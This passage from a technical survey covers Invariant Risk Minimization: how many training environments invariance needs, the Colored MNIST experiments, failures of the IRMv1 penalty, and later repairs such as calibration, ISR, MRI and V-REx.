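A penalty of zero in the training environments is useful only if the predictor is also invariant in new ones. Theorem 9 gives conditions under which this holds for linear models. It assumes that

Y = γ · Z₁ + ε,

where Z₁ is a set of hidden features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. The observed input X, which has d components, is a linear mixture of Z₁ and other hidden features Z₂. The features in Z₂ may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. Some linear map must be able to recover Z₁ from X. The theorem allows for data in which no single component of X is a cause, which is a simple version of the problem with pixels.

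Let Φ be a matrix of rank r, so that it keeps r independent combinations of the inputs. The theorem states that if there are at least

d − r + d/r

training environments in "linear general position", then a classifier on Φ that is optimal in all of them is invariant in every environment of this kind. To define general position, let u be any non-zero vector with d components, and compute

qₑ = E[XXᵀ]u − E[Xε]

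in each training environment. The environments are in general position if, for every choice of u, these vectors span more than d − r dimensions.

In the proof, u is the difference between the predictor's coefficients and the correct ones. If the classifier is optimal in environment e, the normal equations imply that Φqₑ = 0. Since Φ has rank r, the vectors it sends to zero span only d − r dimensions. But if u were not zero, general position would imply that the vectors qₑ span more than d − r dimensions. So u must be zero, and the predictor is correct.

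With 20 inputs, the formula gives 39 environments for a representation of rank 1 and 12 for one of rank 10, so a representation that keeps more information needs fewer environments. The definition of general position requires strictly more environments than the formula gives, so the theorem's "at least" should be "more than", and the minimum counts are 40 and 13.

Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. Its formula gives three environments for a representation of rank 1, but two are enough in the three-variable model. They suggest that in such problems the relation between features and target can match in two environments only if Φ has found the invariant features, although they do not prove when this is true.

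*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proves that, with enough environments, general position holds with probability 1 if the covariances of the inputs are drawn at random. But real environments may differ in only a few respects or not at all. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so treating them as separate environments adds nothing. Splitting a dataset by the value of some variable can produce real differences, but can also destroy the invariant relation. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, constructs training sets in which the environment-dependent correlations have different strengths, instead of relying on existing differences.

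Arjovsky and colleagues proved no such theorem for nonlinear models. They hoped to show that each additional environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible representations, but could not find a nonlinear version of general position that they could prove usually holds. They also left open whether a non-invariant predictor could have both low risk and a low penalty.

The usual losses are convex in a linear classifier, so a derivative of zero at w = 1 shows that w = 1 is optimal. With a nonlinear classifier, a derivative of zero might identify only a saddle point. In his thesis, Arjovsky describes designing penalties for nonlinear classifiers as a completely open problem.

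### Regression on simulated data

The first experiment extends the three-variable model to ten causes and ten effects of the target. Arjovsky and colleagues tested eight versions, which differ in whether hidden variables affect both the inputs and the target, whether the inputs are mixed, and whether the noise changes in the target or in its effects. They trained on 1,000 samples from three environments and used one of the three to choose λ. The theorem requires far more environments for 20 inputs.

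IRM recovered the coefficients most accurately in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction was conservative, as in its earlier applications, and rejected most of the variables. It therefore gave little weight to the effects but also missed many of the causes.

### Colored MNIST

The second experiment uses images and a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset, Colored MNIST, in which colour is a better guide to the label than the shape of the digit during training, but is misleading at test time. They made it from the MNIST handwritten digits in three steps:

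1. Give digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Set a colour bit equal to the final label, flip it with a probability that depends on the environment, and colour the digit red if the bit is 1 and green if it is 0.

The probability of flipping the colour bit is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment. The label noise limits a perfect classifier of shapes to 75% accuracy everywhere. A classifier that uses only colour is right 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. The paper reports means and standard deviations over ten runs:

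| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

ERM's test accuracy was close to the 10% of a classifier that uses only colour. Its training accuracy was above 85%, the highest average that any rule based on shape and colour could be expected to reach, so the network must also have memorised some individual examples. IRM's training accuracy was nearly 17 percentage points lower than ERM's, but its test accuracy was about 50 points higher. The greyscale network had the advantage of images with the colour already removed, and its test accuracy was only 6 points higher than IRM's.

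The IRM network was not perfectly invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the frequency of label 1 against the network's output in each environment. The IRM curves were closer together than the ERM curves, but they separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few examples had extreme outputs to estimate the small differences between the training environments.

Colored MNIST is a favourable test in some respects, because only the link between colour and label changes, and the two training environments differ in that link. The paper acknowledges that matching distributions within each class could in principle solve the task equally well, since the mix of digits and the label frequencies are the same in every environment.

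*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) recreated the dataset and ran each method ten times. ERM reached a test accuracy of 10.5%. Worst-environment training reached 15.2%, which fits the argument that it only reweights the environments. IRM reached 62.8%, with a training accuracy of only 59.3%. The standard deviation of its test accuracy was 9.6 points, nearly four times the originally reported figure.

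They also tested IRM on three similar datasets. On coloured pictures of clothing, IRM averaged 55.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of 12.4 points, while a greyscale network reached 74.7%. On a set of coloured shapes, IRM averaged 51.8%, little better than guessing. IRM still did much better than ERM on all three datasets, but these results suggest that the penalty is hard to optimise reliably even on problems designed for it.

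### When ordinary training is enough

Arjovsky and colleagues do not claim that IRM should always replace ERM. Their paper ends with a dialogue between two students, Eric and Irma, about when ERM works. It can work when some available predictor makes no errors in any environment. That predictor is also invariant, so aiming for zero training error is reasonable, although finding the predictor may take data from very many environments. Colored MNIST has no such predictor because a quarter of its labels are noise.

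Eric also argues that in most image classification the pixels cause the label, because people produce the labels by looking at the pictures. If the annotators agree and follow the same rules in every environment, P(Y|X) stays the same, and Irma concludes that ERM then has a good chance of success. Schölkopf and colleagues instead treat digit recognition as anticausal, since the writer's intention causes the image. The disagreement is partly about whether the label is the digit the writer had in mind or the one an annotator recognised. If the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, no annotator derived the label from the image, so there is less reason to expect P(Y|X) to stay the same.

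Invariance can also be too strict a requirement for a simple model. Suppose Y = X², and X is normally distributed around zero with a variance that changes between environments. X is the only cause of Y, but the only invariant rule of the form "Y = a constant times X" is to always predict zero. In such cases, Eric advises using cross-validation to lower λ and falling back on ERM.

According to Arjovsky's thesis, ERM is essentially the best available method when the training and test environments are random draws from the same larger population, the goal is a low average risk, and nothing else is known about the problem. IRM is meant for cases with few training environments, test environments outside their range, and some reason to believe that an invariant relation exists.

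### A defence of the principle in 2026

Lopez-Paz, one of the four researchers behind IRM, still defends the idea but is more cautious about the method. In his paper *Against All Likelihood* (November 2026), he argues that invariance across circumstances is better evidence of truth than high probability under one distribution. A false statement repeated a million times in a language model's training data becomes probable but is still false. People have better grounds for believing a statement when independent sources agree on it. His book *The Invariance Principle* (2026) develops the same idea and presents IRM as its practical form.

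Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM "was limited", and gives two reasons. The first is that a single label contains only a few bits of information, too few to identify the mechanism behind it. The second is that the original optimisation problem is so hard that researchers had to use approximations such as IRMv1. He also accepts that there is no general method for choosing the environments.

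He suggests that the principle may suit language models better, because a written answer can include the reasoning that led to it. In his proposal, the model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, then answers from each one and keeps only what the answers have in common. For a question about a patient's symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. If the answers have nothing in common, the model should decline to answer.

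Lopez-Paz presents this as a sketch and reports no experiments. The written reasoning would help only if it reflected how the model reached its answer. He also notes that several answers from one model are not independent sources, so an error found throughout its training data could appear in all of them. Exposing such an error would require other models, outside documents or experiments.

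## 2020–2022: how many training environments invariance needs

Theorem 9 of the IRM paper gives a number of training environments that is enough for linear models, but does not cover fewer. In 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that in classification with too few environments, the best solution to the IRM problem relies on environment-dependent features.

### A misleading feature that meets the constraint

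In this model, the label Y is +1 with a fixed probability and −1 otherwise. The d_c invariant features are normally distributed around Yμ_c with variance σ_c². The d_e environment-dependent features are normally distributed around Yμ_e with variance σ_e², where μ_e and σ_e² can change between environments. All the features are independent given the label. The learner sees only a mixture of them, such as an image, from which a suitable function could recover them all. It has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure is due to the number of environments, not the sample size.

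Suppose both labels are equally common, and a feature has mean m when Y = +1, mean −m when Y = −1, and variance v. The log-odds of a positive label are then 2m/v times the feature, so 2m/v is the best weight. IRM requires this weight to be the same in every training environment. An environment-dependent feature meets this requirement if m and v change in proportion.

With several environment-dependent features, a learner can often construct such a feature by combining them. Suppose there are two, with these values when Y = +1:

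| Training environment | Mean of first feature | Mean of second feature | Variance of each | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | −1 | 1 | 6 and −2 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 |

Neither feature has a stable weight, but a combination of them does. Let T be 0.6 times the first feature plus 0.8 times the second. T has mean 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 in the first environment and 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 in the second. Because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, its variance is also 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second. The best weight on T is therefore 2 in both.

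Now add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 2, whose best weight is always 1. A representation that consists of this feature and T satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. The error rates, in per cent, are:

| Environment | Invariant feature only | Invariant feature and T | T only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training environment | 24.0 | 11.0 | 15.9 |
| Second training environment | 24.0 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
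| First, with the environment-dependent means reversed | 24.0 | 65.8 | 84.1 |
| Second, with the environment-dependent means reversed | 24.0 | 82.9 | 92.1 |

IRM selects the predictor with the lowest training risk among those that satisfy the constraint, so it uses the representation that includes T. Raising λ does not help, because the penalty is already zero.

The second part of Theorem 5.1 generalises this example. Each training environment adds one linear equation, which requires the mean of T to be proportional to the variance of T in that environment. T has d_e coefficients, so if there are d_e or fewer environments and their means are linearly independent, the equations have a solution. The resulting predictor has a lower logistic loss and a lower error rate in training than the best invariant predictor.

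Some alternatives to IRM fail under the same construction. One of them penalises differences in risk between environments. If the variances are equal, T has the same distribution given the label in every training environment, so the risks are equal and this penalty is also zero.

### The threshold, and a gap at d_e + 1

By the first part of Theorem 5.1, if there are more than d_e environments, every linear representation that satisfies the constraint with a non-zero classifier must ignore the environment-dependent features. This requirement is simpler than the one in Theorem 9, which depends on the total number of components in the observed input.

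The theorem assumes two conditions, which Rosenfeld and colleagues describe as mild. The first is that no environment's mean is a weighted sum of the others with weights that add up to 1. For the second, write one environment's mean as a combination of the others with coefficients αᵢ, and compute

(σ² − Σ αᵢσᵢ²) / (1 − Σ αᵢ),

where σ² is the variance in that environment and the σᵢ² are those in the others. This ratio must differ between at least two environments.

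The second condition cannot hold with exactly d_e + 1 environments whose means span all d_e dimensions, because the means then satisfy only one linear relation. Solving that relation for a different environment changes the coefficients but not the ratio.

The conclusion can also fail, as a small example shows. The invariant feature still has mean 1 and variance 2, and a single environment-dependent feature has mean 2 and variance 1 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 2 in the second. Since d_e = 1, two environments should be enough. But the sum of the two features has mean 3 and variance 3 in the first environment, and mean 4 and variance 4 in the second, so its best weight is 2 in both. A classifier based on the sum therefore satisfies the constraint. It misclassifies 4.2% of training inputs in the first environment and 2.3% in the second, compared with 24.0% for the invariant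 feature alone.

Changing these numbers slightly does not remove the problem, because a slightly different weighted sum then works. With d_e + 2 environments, the equations have such a solution only for special values of the means and variances. A general guarantee therefore needs one more environment than the theorem suggests.

This gap does not always matter. Rosenfeld and colleagues simulated three invariant and six environment-dependent features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, while the environment-dependent ones allowed 99.8% as long as their correlations held. Over five runs, IRM with up to six environments mostly behaved like ERM and failed badly when the correlations reversed. With more than six, it performed much like the best invariant predictor. For some means and variances, no misleading solution exists with d_e + 1 environments, and when one does exist, an optimiser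 may not find it. The researchers had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully, because IRM otherwise often collapsed to the ERM solution.

### Predictors that use no invariant features

A solution that used environment-dependent features only slightly might do little harm. Theorem 5.3 excludes this reassurance by considering a predictor that uses T and nothing else. With d_e or fewer environments and linearly independent means, such a predictor satisfies the IRM constraint. It also has a lower error rate than the best invariant predictor in every training environment where T has a larger ratio of mean to standard deviation than the best combination of the invariant features. (There is one more condition, which fails only when the labels are very unbalanced.)

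In the example with two environment-dependent features, this ratio for T is 1 in one environment and 1.41 in the other, compared with 0.71 for the invariant feature. T alone therefore gives a lower training error than the invariant feature in both environments, as the table of error rates shows.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many environments it takes for T to lose this advantage. When every variance was 1, it took roughly d_e − d_c environments, which would be about 95 for 100 environment-dependent and 5 invariant features. However, the simulations gave the environment-dependent features larger means, on average, than the invariant features. T would lose its advantage sooner if the environment-dependent features were weaker.

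### A nonlinear predictor that only looks invariant

Theorem 6.1 covers observations that are a nonlinear function of the features. The learner may then use a representation that behaves differently in different regions of the input space. Suppose that each environment-dependent feature has variance 1, and draw a ball around each training mean μ_e and its mirror image −μ_e, where the examples with the opposite label lie. The representation works as follows:

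- If the environment-dependent features lie inside one of the balls, it returns only the invariant features.
- If they lie outside all the balls, it returns every feature, and the classifier applies the weights that ERM would choose.

In high dimensions, nearly all examples lie at a distance of about √d_e from their mean. A ball of radius √(εd_e), with ε somewhat above 1, therefore contains almost all of them. The share of training examples outside the balls is at most

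p = exp(−d_e × min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With 100 environment-dependent features and ε = 2, the probability p that an example falls outside the balls is about 0.000004, so a learner would need around 270,000 examples to expect one outside. The IRMv1 penalty is at most proportional to p², so it is almost zero. If ERM's weights do better than the invariant ones on these rare examples, they reduce training risk by an amount proportional to p. For any fixed λ, this reduction outweighs the penalty once p is small enough.

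The predictor fails in a test environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e from every training mean and its mirror image. It then agrees with ERM on all but a share q of test examples, where

q = 2E/(δ√π) × exp(−δ²)

and E is the number of training environments. If the correlations are also reversed strongly enough, its error rate is above 0.975 − q. With five training environments and δ = 2.5, q is 0.004, so the predictor errs on more than 97% of test examples.

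This last result needs two further assumptions. ERM's weights on the environment-dependent features must be reasonably good in each training environment, and the test mean must be a reversed combination of the training means, large enough for the environment-dependent features to outweigh the invariant ones. Exactly reversing one training environment is not enough, because the test mean would then be −μ_e and the test examples would lie inside the existing balls, where the predictor classifies them with the invariant features.

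This result is open to the objection that the test environment barely overlaps with the training environments. With 100 features, ε = 2 and δ = 2.5, the proof requires the means to be 39 standard deviations apart. About 15 would be enough, but two such distributions still have almost no overlap. No refinement of the proof could change this. If a predictor matches the invariant one on nearly all training examples but matches ERM on nearly all test examples, some region must contain nearly all the training examples and almost none of the test examples. By the earlier argument about two worlds with opposite labels, no learner can guarantee low error outside that region without further assumptions.

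Environments with little overlap may be common, and they are the ones IRM was meant for. If each of 100 features shifts by 1.5 standard deviations, the means are 15 standard deviations apart, although no single feature has changed dramatically. The theorem shows that a low IRMv1 penalty cannot guarantee invariance far from the training data, but not that gradient descent would find this predictor, which needs a representation that switches at the edges of the balls.

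### When IRM needs no more data than ERM

With enough environments, the number of examples becomes the main concern. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how many examples empirical risk minimisation and IRM need. The version of IRM it studies minimises the average risk among predictors whose estimated penalty is at most a small number ε.

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM are almost equivalent. If the class of predictors contains the correct one, both approach E[Y | X] as the amount of data grows. For a large class, their guarantees require similar sample sizes. With a million candidate predictors and a 5% chance of failure, for example, IRM's guarantee requires about 4% more examples than ERM's.

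ERM and IRM differ when an environment-dependent feature is an effect of the target or shares a hidden cause with it. In the linear and polynomial regression models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM converges to the wrong predictor in these cases, even with unlimited data. IRM gets within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance takes about 16 times as many examples.

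This does not contradict Theorem 5.1, because the guarantee also requires many varied environments. If the target is a polynomial of degree p in the hidden causes and the input has n components, the required number of environments grows in proportion to nᵖ. For 20 inputs, that is on the order of 20 environments for a linear model and 400 for a quadratic one. (Two other researchers found an error in the original proof for the linear case. The corrected version keeps the main conclusions.)

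Experiments on variants of Colored MNIST fitted this division. In one variant, Ahuja and colleagues created the link between colour and label by selecting which coloured digits to keep, so the shape still fully determined the label. ERM and IRM had similar test errors. In another, the colour carried information about which labels had been flipped. IRM's error was 45%, only slightly better than guessing, and ERM's was about 70%. IRM also had a lower error than ERM on the original dataset and on a mixture of the two kinds of correlation.

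### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the cases it gives a 90% probability are positive. In *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) propose checking calibration separately in each training environment. If 85% of the cases given a 90% probability are positive in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may rely on features whose relation to the label differs between hospitals.

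This condition is closely related to IRM's. IRM's definition of invariance, applied to the classifier's output, requires each output value to have the same frequency of positive labels in every environment. Wald and colleagues prove that any classifier with this property can be calibrated in all environments by adjusting its output values, without increasing its squared error in any of them.

They also prove that calibration excludes environment-dependent features in a Gaussian model like that of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but with general covariance matrices. Let Σᵢ be the covariance matrix of these features within each class in environment i, and μᵢ the difference between their means in the two classes. For every non-zero vector u, compute

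Σᵢu + μᵢ

in each environment and append a 1 to the result. These extended vectors must span d_e + 1 dimensions. If they do, any linear classifier that is calibrated in all the training environments gives the environment-dependent features zero weight, so it stays calibrated in new ones. With more than 2d_e environments, the condition holds except for special values of the means and covariances.

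The example with a single environment-dependent feature shows why the rank condition matters. The differences between the class means are 4 and 6, and the variances are 1 and 2. At u = −2, Σᵢu + μᵢ is 2 in both environments, so the vectors span one dimension instead of two, and the misleading classifier is calibrated in both environments. In a third environment, where the feature has mean 1 and variance 1, the classifier gives a probability of 88% when the two features sum to 1, but the true frequency is 79%, so requiring calibration there too would rule the classifier out.

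For a linear regression whose inputs are causes of the target and environment-dependent effects of it, more than max(d_c + 2, d_e) environments are enough under similar conditions, where d_c is the number of causes and calibration applies to the predicted mean and variance. Calibration is familiar to practitioners and measurable, but these results do not reduce the number of environments needed below roughly d_e. Calibration also has to be combined with a test of accuracy, because a classifier that always predicts the average frequency is calibrated whenever that frequency is the same in every environment.

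### Methods that need fewer environments

Fewer training environments can be enough if the invariant features have the same distribution within each class in every environment, which is a stronger assumption than IRM's. The assumption holds in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, but not for X₁ in the three-variable model, because the variance of X₁ given Y changes with σ².

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use the assumption in two algorithms. The first, ISR-Mean, averages the inputs of the positive examples in each environment. Only the environment-dependent features can make these averages differ. With d_e + 1 environments in general position, the differences span every direction in which these features affect the input. The algorithm projects the data onto the remaining directions and trains an ordinary classifier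 there.

The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of the positive examples across environments and needs only two environments. In the example with two environment-dependent features, the invariant feature has variance 2 in both environments, while the variance of each of the other two features rises from 1 to 2. ISR-Cov therefore recovers the invariant feature from the same two environments in which IRM favours T. ISR-Mean would need a third environment.

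Both algorithms avoid IRM's difficult optimisation problem, but both require the number of invariant features as input. ISR-Cov also requires all the environment-dependent variances to change together. If only the first feature's variance had changed, the differences would be 0, 1 and 0, and the algorithm could not distinguish the second feature from the invariant one.

In simulations with five features of each kind, Wang and colleagues found that ISR-Mean matched the best invariant predictor once there were more than five environments. ISR-Cov did so with two environments, provided the variances differed. A later extension uses the means of several classes and, according to *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023), needs about d_e/k + 1 environments for k classes.

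In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) assume that the covariance matrix of the environment-dependent features has a random component in each environment. A constant number of environments would then be enough for a simple algorithm, but they call that algorithm "extremely brittle" because it relies so heavily on the assumed model. Wang and colleagues note that a later version of the paper includes an algorithm similar to ISR-Cov.

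Iterative feature matching instead divides the training environments into groups. The first round finds the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across the first group. Each later round applies the same test to the surviving combinations with a new group, until only the known number of invariant features remains. A misleading combination may match in one group by coincidence, but is unlikely to do so again in the next. If each round removes half of the remaining environment-dependent features, eliminating 1,024 of them takes about ten rounds. Chen and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions, IRM can still accept a misleading feature when there are d_e or fewer environments.

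The last column of the table applies each result to 5 invariant and 100 environment-dependent features, observed as 105 input components. The thresholds hold except for special values of the means and variances.

| Method | Main assumption | Environments needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear regression (Theorem 9) | Linear mixture, representation of rank r | More than d − r + d/r | 122, for r = 5 |
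| IRM, linear classification (Rosenfeld and colleagues) | Gaussian features, equal variances within an environment | d_e + 2, with the correction above | 102 |
| IRM, polynomial regression (Ahuja and colleagues) | Target of degree p in the hidden causes | On the order of nᵖ | About 100 for p = 1, 10,000 for p = 2 |
| Calibration, classification (Wald and colleagues) | Gaussian features, rank condition | More than 2d_e | 201 |
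| ISR-Mean (Wang and colleagues) | Invariant features have fixed class means | d_e + 1 | 101 |
| ISR-Multiclass (Wang and Balasubramaniam) | As above, with k classes | About d_e/k + 1 | 11, for k = 10 |
| Iterative feature matching (Chen and colleagues) | Random covariances | Grows with log d_e | No exact number |
| ISR-Cov (Wang and colleagues) | All environment-dependent variances change together | 2 | 2 |

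Success on real data does not necessarily confirm these counts. Wang and colleagues applied their algorithms to the features of a trained network on Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds. For a network trained by ERM, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and to 82.5% with ISR-Cov. The data had only two environments, land and water backgrounds, so the theorem for ISR-Mean would cover at most one environment-dependent feature. All four combinations also appeared in training, so the test measured accuracy on rare combinations, not in an unseen environment.

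## 2021–2026: failures of the practical objective and the proposed repairs

Having more training environments helps only if the learner enforces invariance across them. In practice, researchers use IRMv1, whose penalty measures only whether rescaling all of a predictor's outputs by a common factor would lower the risk in any environment. A predictor can have zero penalty in every environment and still rely on an environment-dependent feature.

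### What a single scale factor misses

Kamath and colleagues found such a predictor in the two-bit model. They set the first bit's rate of disagreement with the label to 10% and the second bit's to 20% and 25% in the two training environments, so the first bit is the more reliable one in both. They then compared ERM, the full IRM problem and the scalar version, which requires the IRMv1 penalty to be exactly zero. The losses are half the squared error:

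| How often the second bit disagrees with the label | ERM | Full IRM | Scalar version | Always predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| 25% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| 90% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

The scalar version does worse than ERM at 90% because it gives the second bit a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.25 under ERM and zero under full IRM.

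Léon Bottou, one of the four researchers behind IRM, worked out why. Let a be the correlation between the first bit and the label, which is 0.8, and let b be the correlation between the second bit and the label, which is 0.6 and 0.5 in training. For a predictor f = w₁X₁ + w₂X₂, the penalty is zero when E[f²] = E[fY], or

w₁² + w₂² + 2w₁w₂ab = w₁a + w₂b.

If w₁ = 1/(2a), the two terms containing b cancel, leaving w₁² + w₂² = ½. So w₁ is 0.625 and w₂ is 0.33 or −0.33. The remaining equation doesn't depend on b, so the predictor passes the check in every environment, and even infinitely many training environments would not exclude it.

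This predictor is too confident when the bits agree and too cautious when they disagree. In the second training environment, it outputs 0.96 when both bits are +1, although the average label there is 0.93. When only the first bit is +1, it outputs 0.29, and the average label is 0.50. Scaling all the outputs up would reduce one error and increase the other, so multiplying them all by a common factor cannot lower the risk. Full IRM compares the average label across environments separately for each output value. In the first environment, the averages at these two outputs are 0.95 and 0.38, rather than 0.93 and 0.50, so full IRM rejects the predictor.

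The extra solutions exist only if a² is above ½, which means the first bit must disagree with the label less than 14.6% of the time (or more than 85.4%). Colored MNIST, the dataset that made IRM known, could not reveal this problem because its first bit disagrees 25% of the time. In the example, raising λ, the weight on the penalty, increases the reliance on the second bit, because it moves the solution smoothly from ERM's towards the scalar version's. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss when the first bit disagrees less than 7.7% of the time.

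The failure was milder in neural networks. The researchers trained networks on Colored MNIST 100 times with random settings. At the original rates of disagreement, IRMv1 had a much lower test loss than ERM. At the new rates, the two did about equally well, and for both methods the run with the best training objective had about the same test loss as always predicting 0. The exact solutions imply that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM, and this difference was clearest when a network processed colour and shape separately and colour was the invariant feature.

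### Small samples and unseen environments

Exact invariance is also fragile when the learner has only a sample from each environment. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the first bit disagrees with the label 25% of the time. To imitate sampling error, they changed these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and changed the second bit's rates by similar amounts. The best weights on the first bit become 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single weight is optimal in all three environments, and the scalar version can only predict 0.

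IRMv1 tolerates such errors at moderate values of λ, but abruptly switches to predicting 0 as λ increases. This is a problem because enforcing invariance requires a large λ. Kamath and colleagues suggest increasing λ with the sample size, or accepting any classifier whose risk is within some ε of the best in each environment. They leave open how to implement the second idea for full IRM.

They also asked when a predictor that is invariant in training will be invariant in all other environments. In the two-bit model, any two different training environments are enough, because the quantity that must be zero is a linear function of the second bit's rate of disagreement. In general, even a continuum of environments may not be enough. Suppose the environments lie along a path. Over the first quarter of the path, the second bit's rate rises from 0% to 30% while the first bit's stays at 10%. After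 that, the second bit's rate stays fixed and the first bit's starts to rise. Someone with data from every environment in the first quarter would wrongly conclude that the first bit is invariant.

A positive result holds for analytic paths, on which the behaviour in any short stretch determines the behaviour everywhere. If inputs and labels take finitely many values, almost any two environments on such a path are enough to identify the predictors that satisfy full IRM. The proof for the scalar version requires a continuum of training environments. Training data cannot confirm that a path is analytic, since the path in the counterexample looks smooth until it turns.

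### Keeping the features fixed given the label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the scalar failure to the condition E[fY] = E[f²], which can hold in every environment even when both sides change between environments. For the misleading predictor, both sides equal 0.70 in the first training environment and 0.67 in the second.

Their method, MRI, instead requires the predictor's average output for each label to be the same in every environment. The practical version requires only that E[fY] be the same in every environment. This rejects the misleading predictor, whose values of E[fY], 0.70 and 0.67, differ. In the two-bit model, E[fY] is w₁a + w₂b, so when b changes between environments, E[fY] stays constant only if w₂ is zero. For a linear predictor, the constraint is also linear in the weights, so with squared loss the problem is convex and has no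 misleading local solutions, unlike IRMv1's.

For linear predictors, Huh and Baidya prove that their method removes all d_e environment-dependent features if there are more than d_e training environments in general position. The proof doesn't require Gaussian features. With fewer environments, some combination of these features can still satisfy the method's constraint. In the earlier example, two such features have means for positive labels of 3 and −1 in one environment and 2 and 1 in the other, so twice the first feature plus the second has a mean of 5 in both.

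The repair assumes that label frequencies and the average values of the invariant features for each label are the same in every environment. Neither assumption holds in the three-variable model, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. E[X₁Y] equals σ², the variance of X₁, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so using X₁ as the prediction violates the method's constraint. The best predictor that satisfies the constraint always predicts 0. Counting labels is enough to check the first assumption in the training environments. The second is harder to check when the data contain only a mixture of the features, and no training data can show that either assumption will hold in the test environment.

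*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Guo, Zhang and colleagues, proposes a related repair for cases in which the environment strongly influences both the label and a misleading feature. It reports that IRM's performance can fall dramatically in such cases. An extreme version of the cow example suggests why. Suppose every picture from one country shows pasture and 90% show cows, while every picture from another shows desert and 10% show cows. IRM requires the probability of a cow given the background to be the same in every country where that background occurs. Each background occurs in only one country, so a classifier based on the background meets this constraint.

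Guo and colleagues add a penalty that matches the distribution of the representation within each class across environments. In this example, all the cows stand on pasture in one country and in a desert in the other, so the penalty rejects the background. They report that the combination works on several variants of Colored MNIST they designed to expose the problem. The method assumes that useful features have the same distribution within each class across environments, which can fail, as in the earlier example of 3s and 4s. A mismatch can be detected in the training data, but it does not show whether the feature is misleading or the assumption is wrong.

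### Requiring equal risks

An invariant predictor can still have a different risk in each environment. Kamath and colleagues show how this can make even full IRM choose the wrong predictor when it has all the right training environments. Their example has two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label for a given value of either feature is 0.3 times that value, so each feature alone gives an invariant predictor, but no invariant predictor uses both.

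The first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The second gives a loss between about 0.455 and 0.50, depending on how often it is zero and therefore uninformative. If the second feature is informative in all the training environments, IRM selects it. The second feature's worst-case loss is 0.50, the same as always predicting 0.

Requiring equal risks would exclude the second feature. Krueger and colleagues (2021) proposed a method of this kind called risk extrapolation (REx). Its usual version, V-REx, minimises the average training risk plus a multiple of the variance of the risks across environments. V-REx also avoids the scalar failure in the two-bit model. The part of that model's loss that depends on b is w₂b(w₁a − 1), so the loss is the same in every environment only if w₂ = 0 or w₁ = 1/a = 1.25. Setting w₁ = 1.25 gives a loss of at least 0.28, while using the first bit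 alone gives 0.18, so V-REx with a large penalty selects the first bit.

However, equal risk identifies the cause only if the unavoidable error is the same everywhere. The three-variable model shows what happens otherwise. Let v₁ be the variance of X₁, v_Y that of the noise in Y, and v₂ that of the noise in X₂. The risk of a linear predictor is

(1 − w₁ − w₂)²v₁ + (1 − w₂)²v_Y + w₂²v₂.

If one of these variances changes freely between environments, the risk can stay equal only if the factor in front of that variance is zero. IRM has a similar condition, with u = w₁ + w₂:

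(u² − u)v₁ + (w₂² − w₂)v_Y + w₂²v₂ = 0 in every environment.

Suppose the variances that change do so independently over enough environments, and let v₁, v_Y and v₂ be around 10, 10 and 1. The best predictors that satisfy each condition then use these inputs:

| Variances that change | Equal risk | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ | X₁ and X₂ (least squares) | X₁ and X₂ (least squares) |
| v₂ | X₁ | X₁ |
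| v_Y | X₂ | X₂, with a weight of −0.11 on X₁ |
| v₁ and v₂ | X₁ | X₁ |
| v₁ and v_Y | X₂ | X₁ |
| v_Y and v₂, or all three | No predictor qualifies | X₁ |

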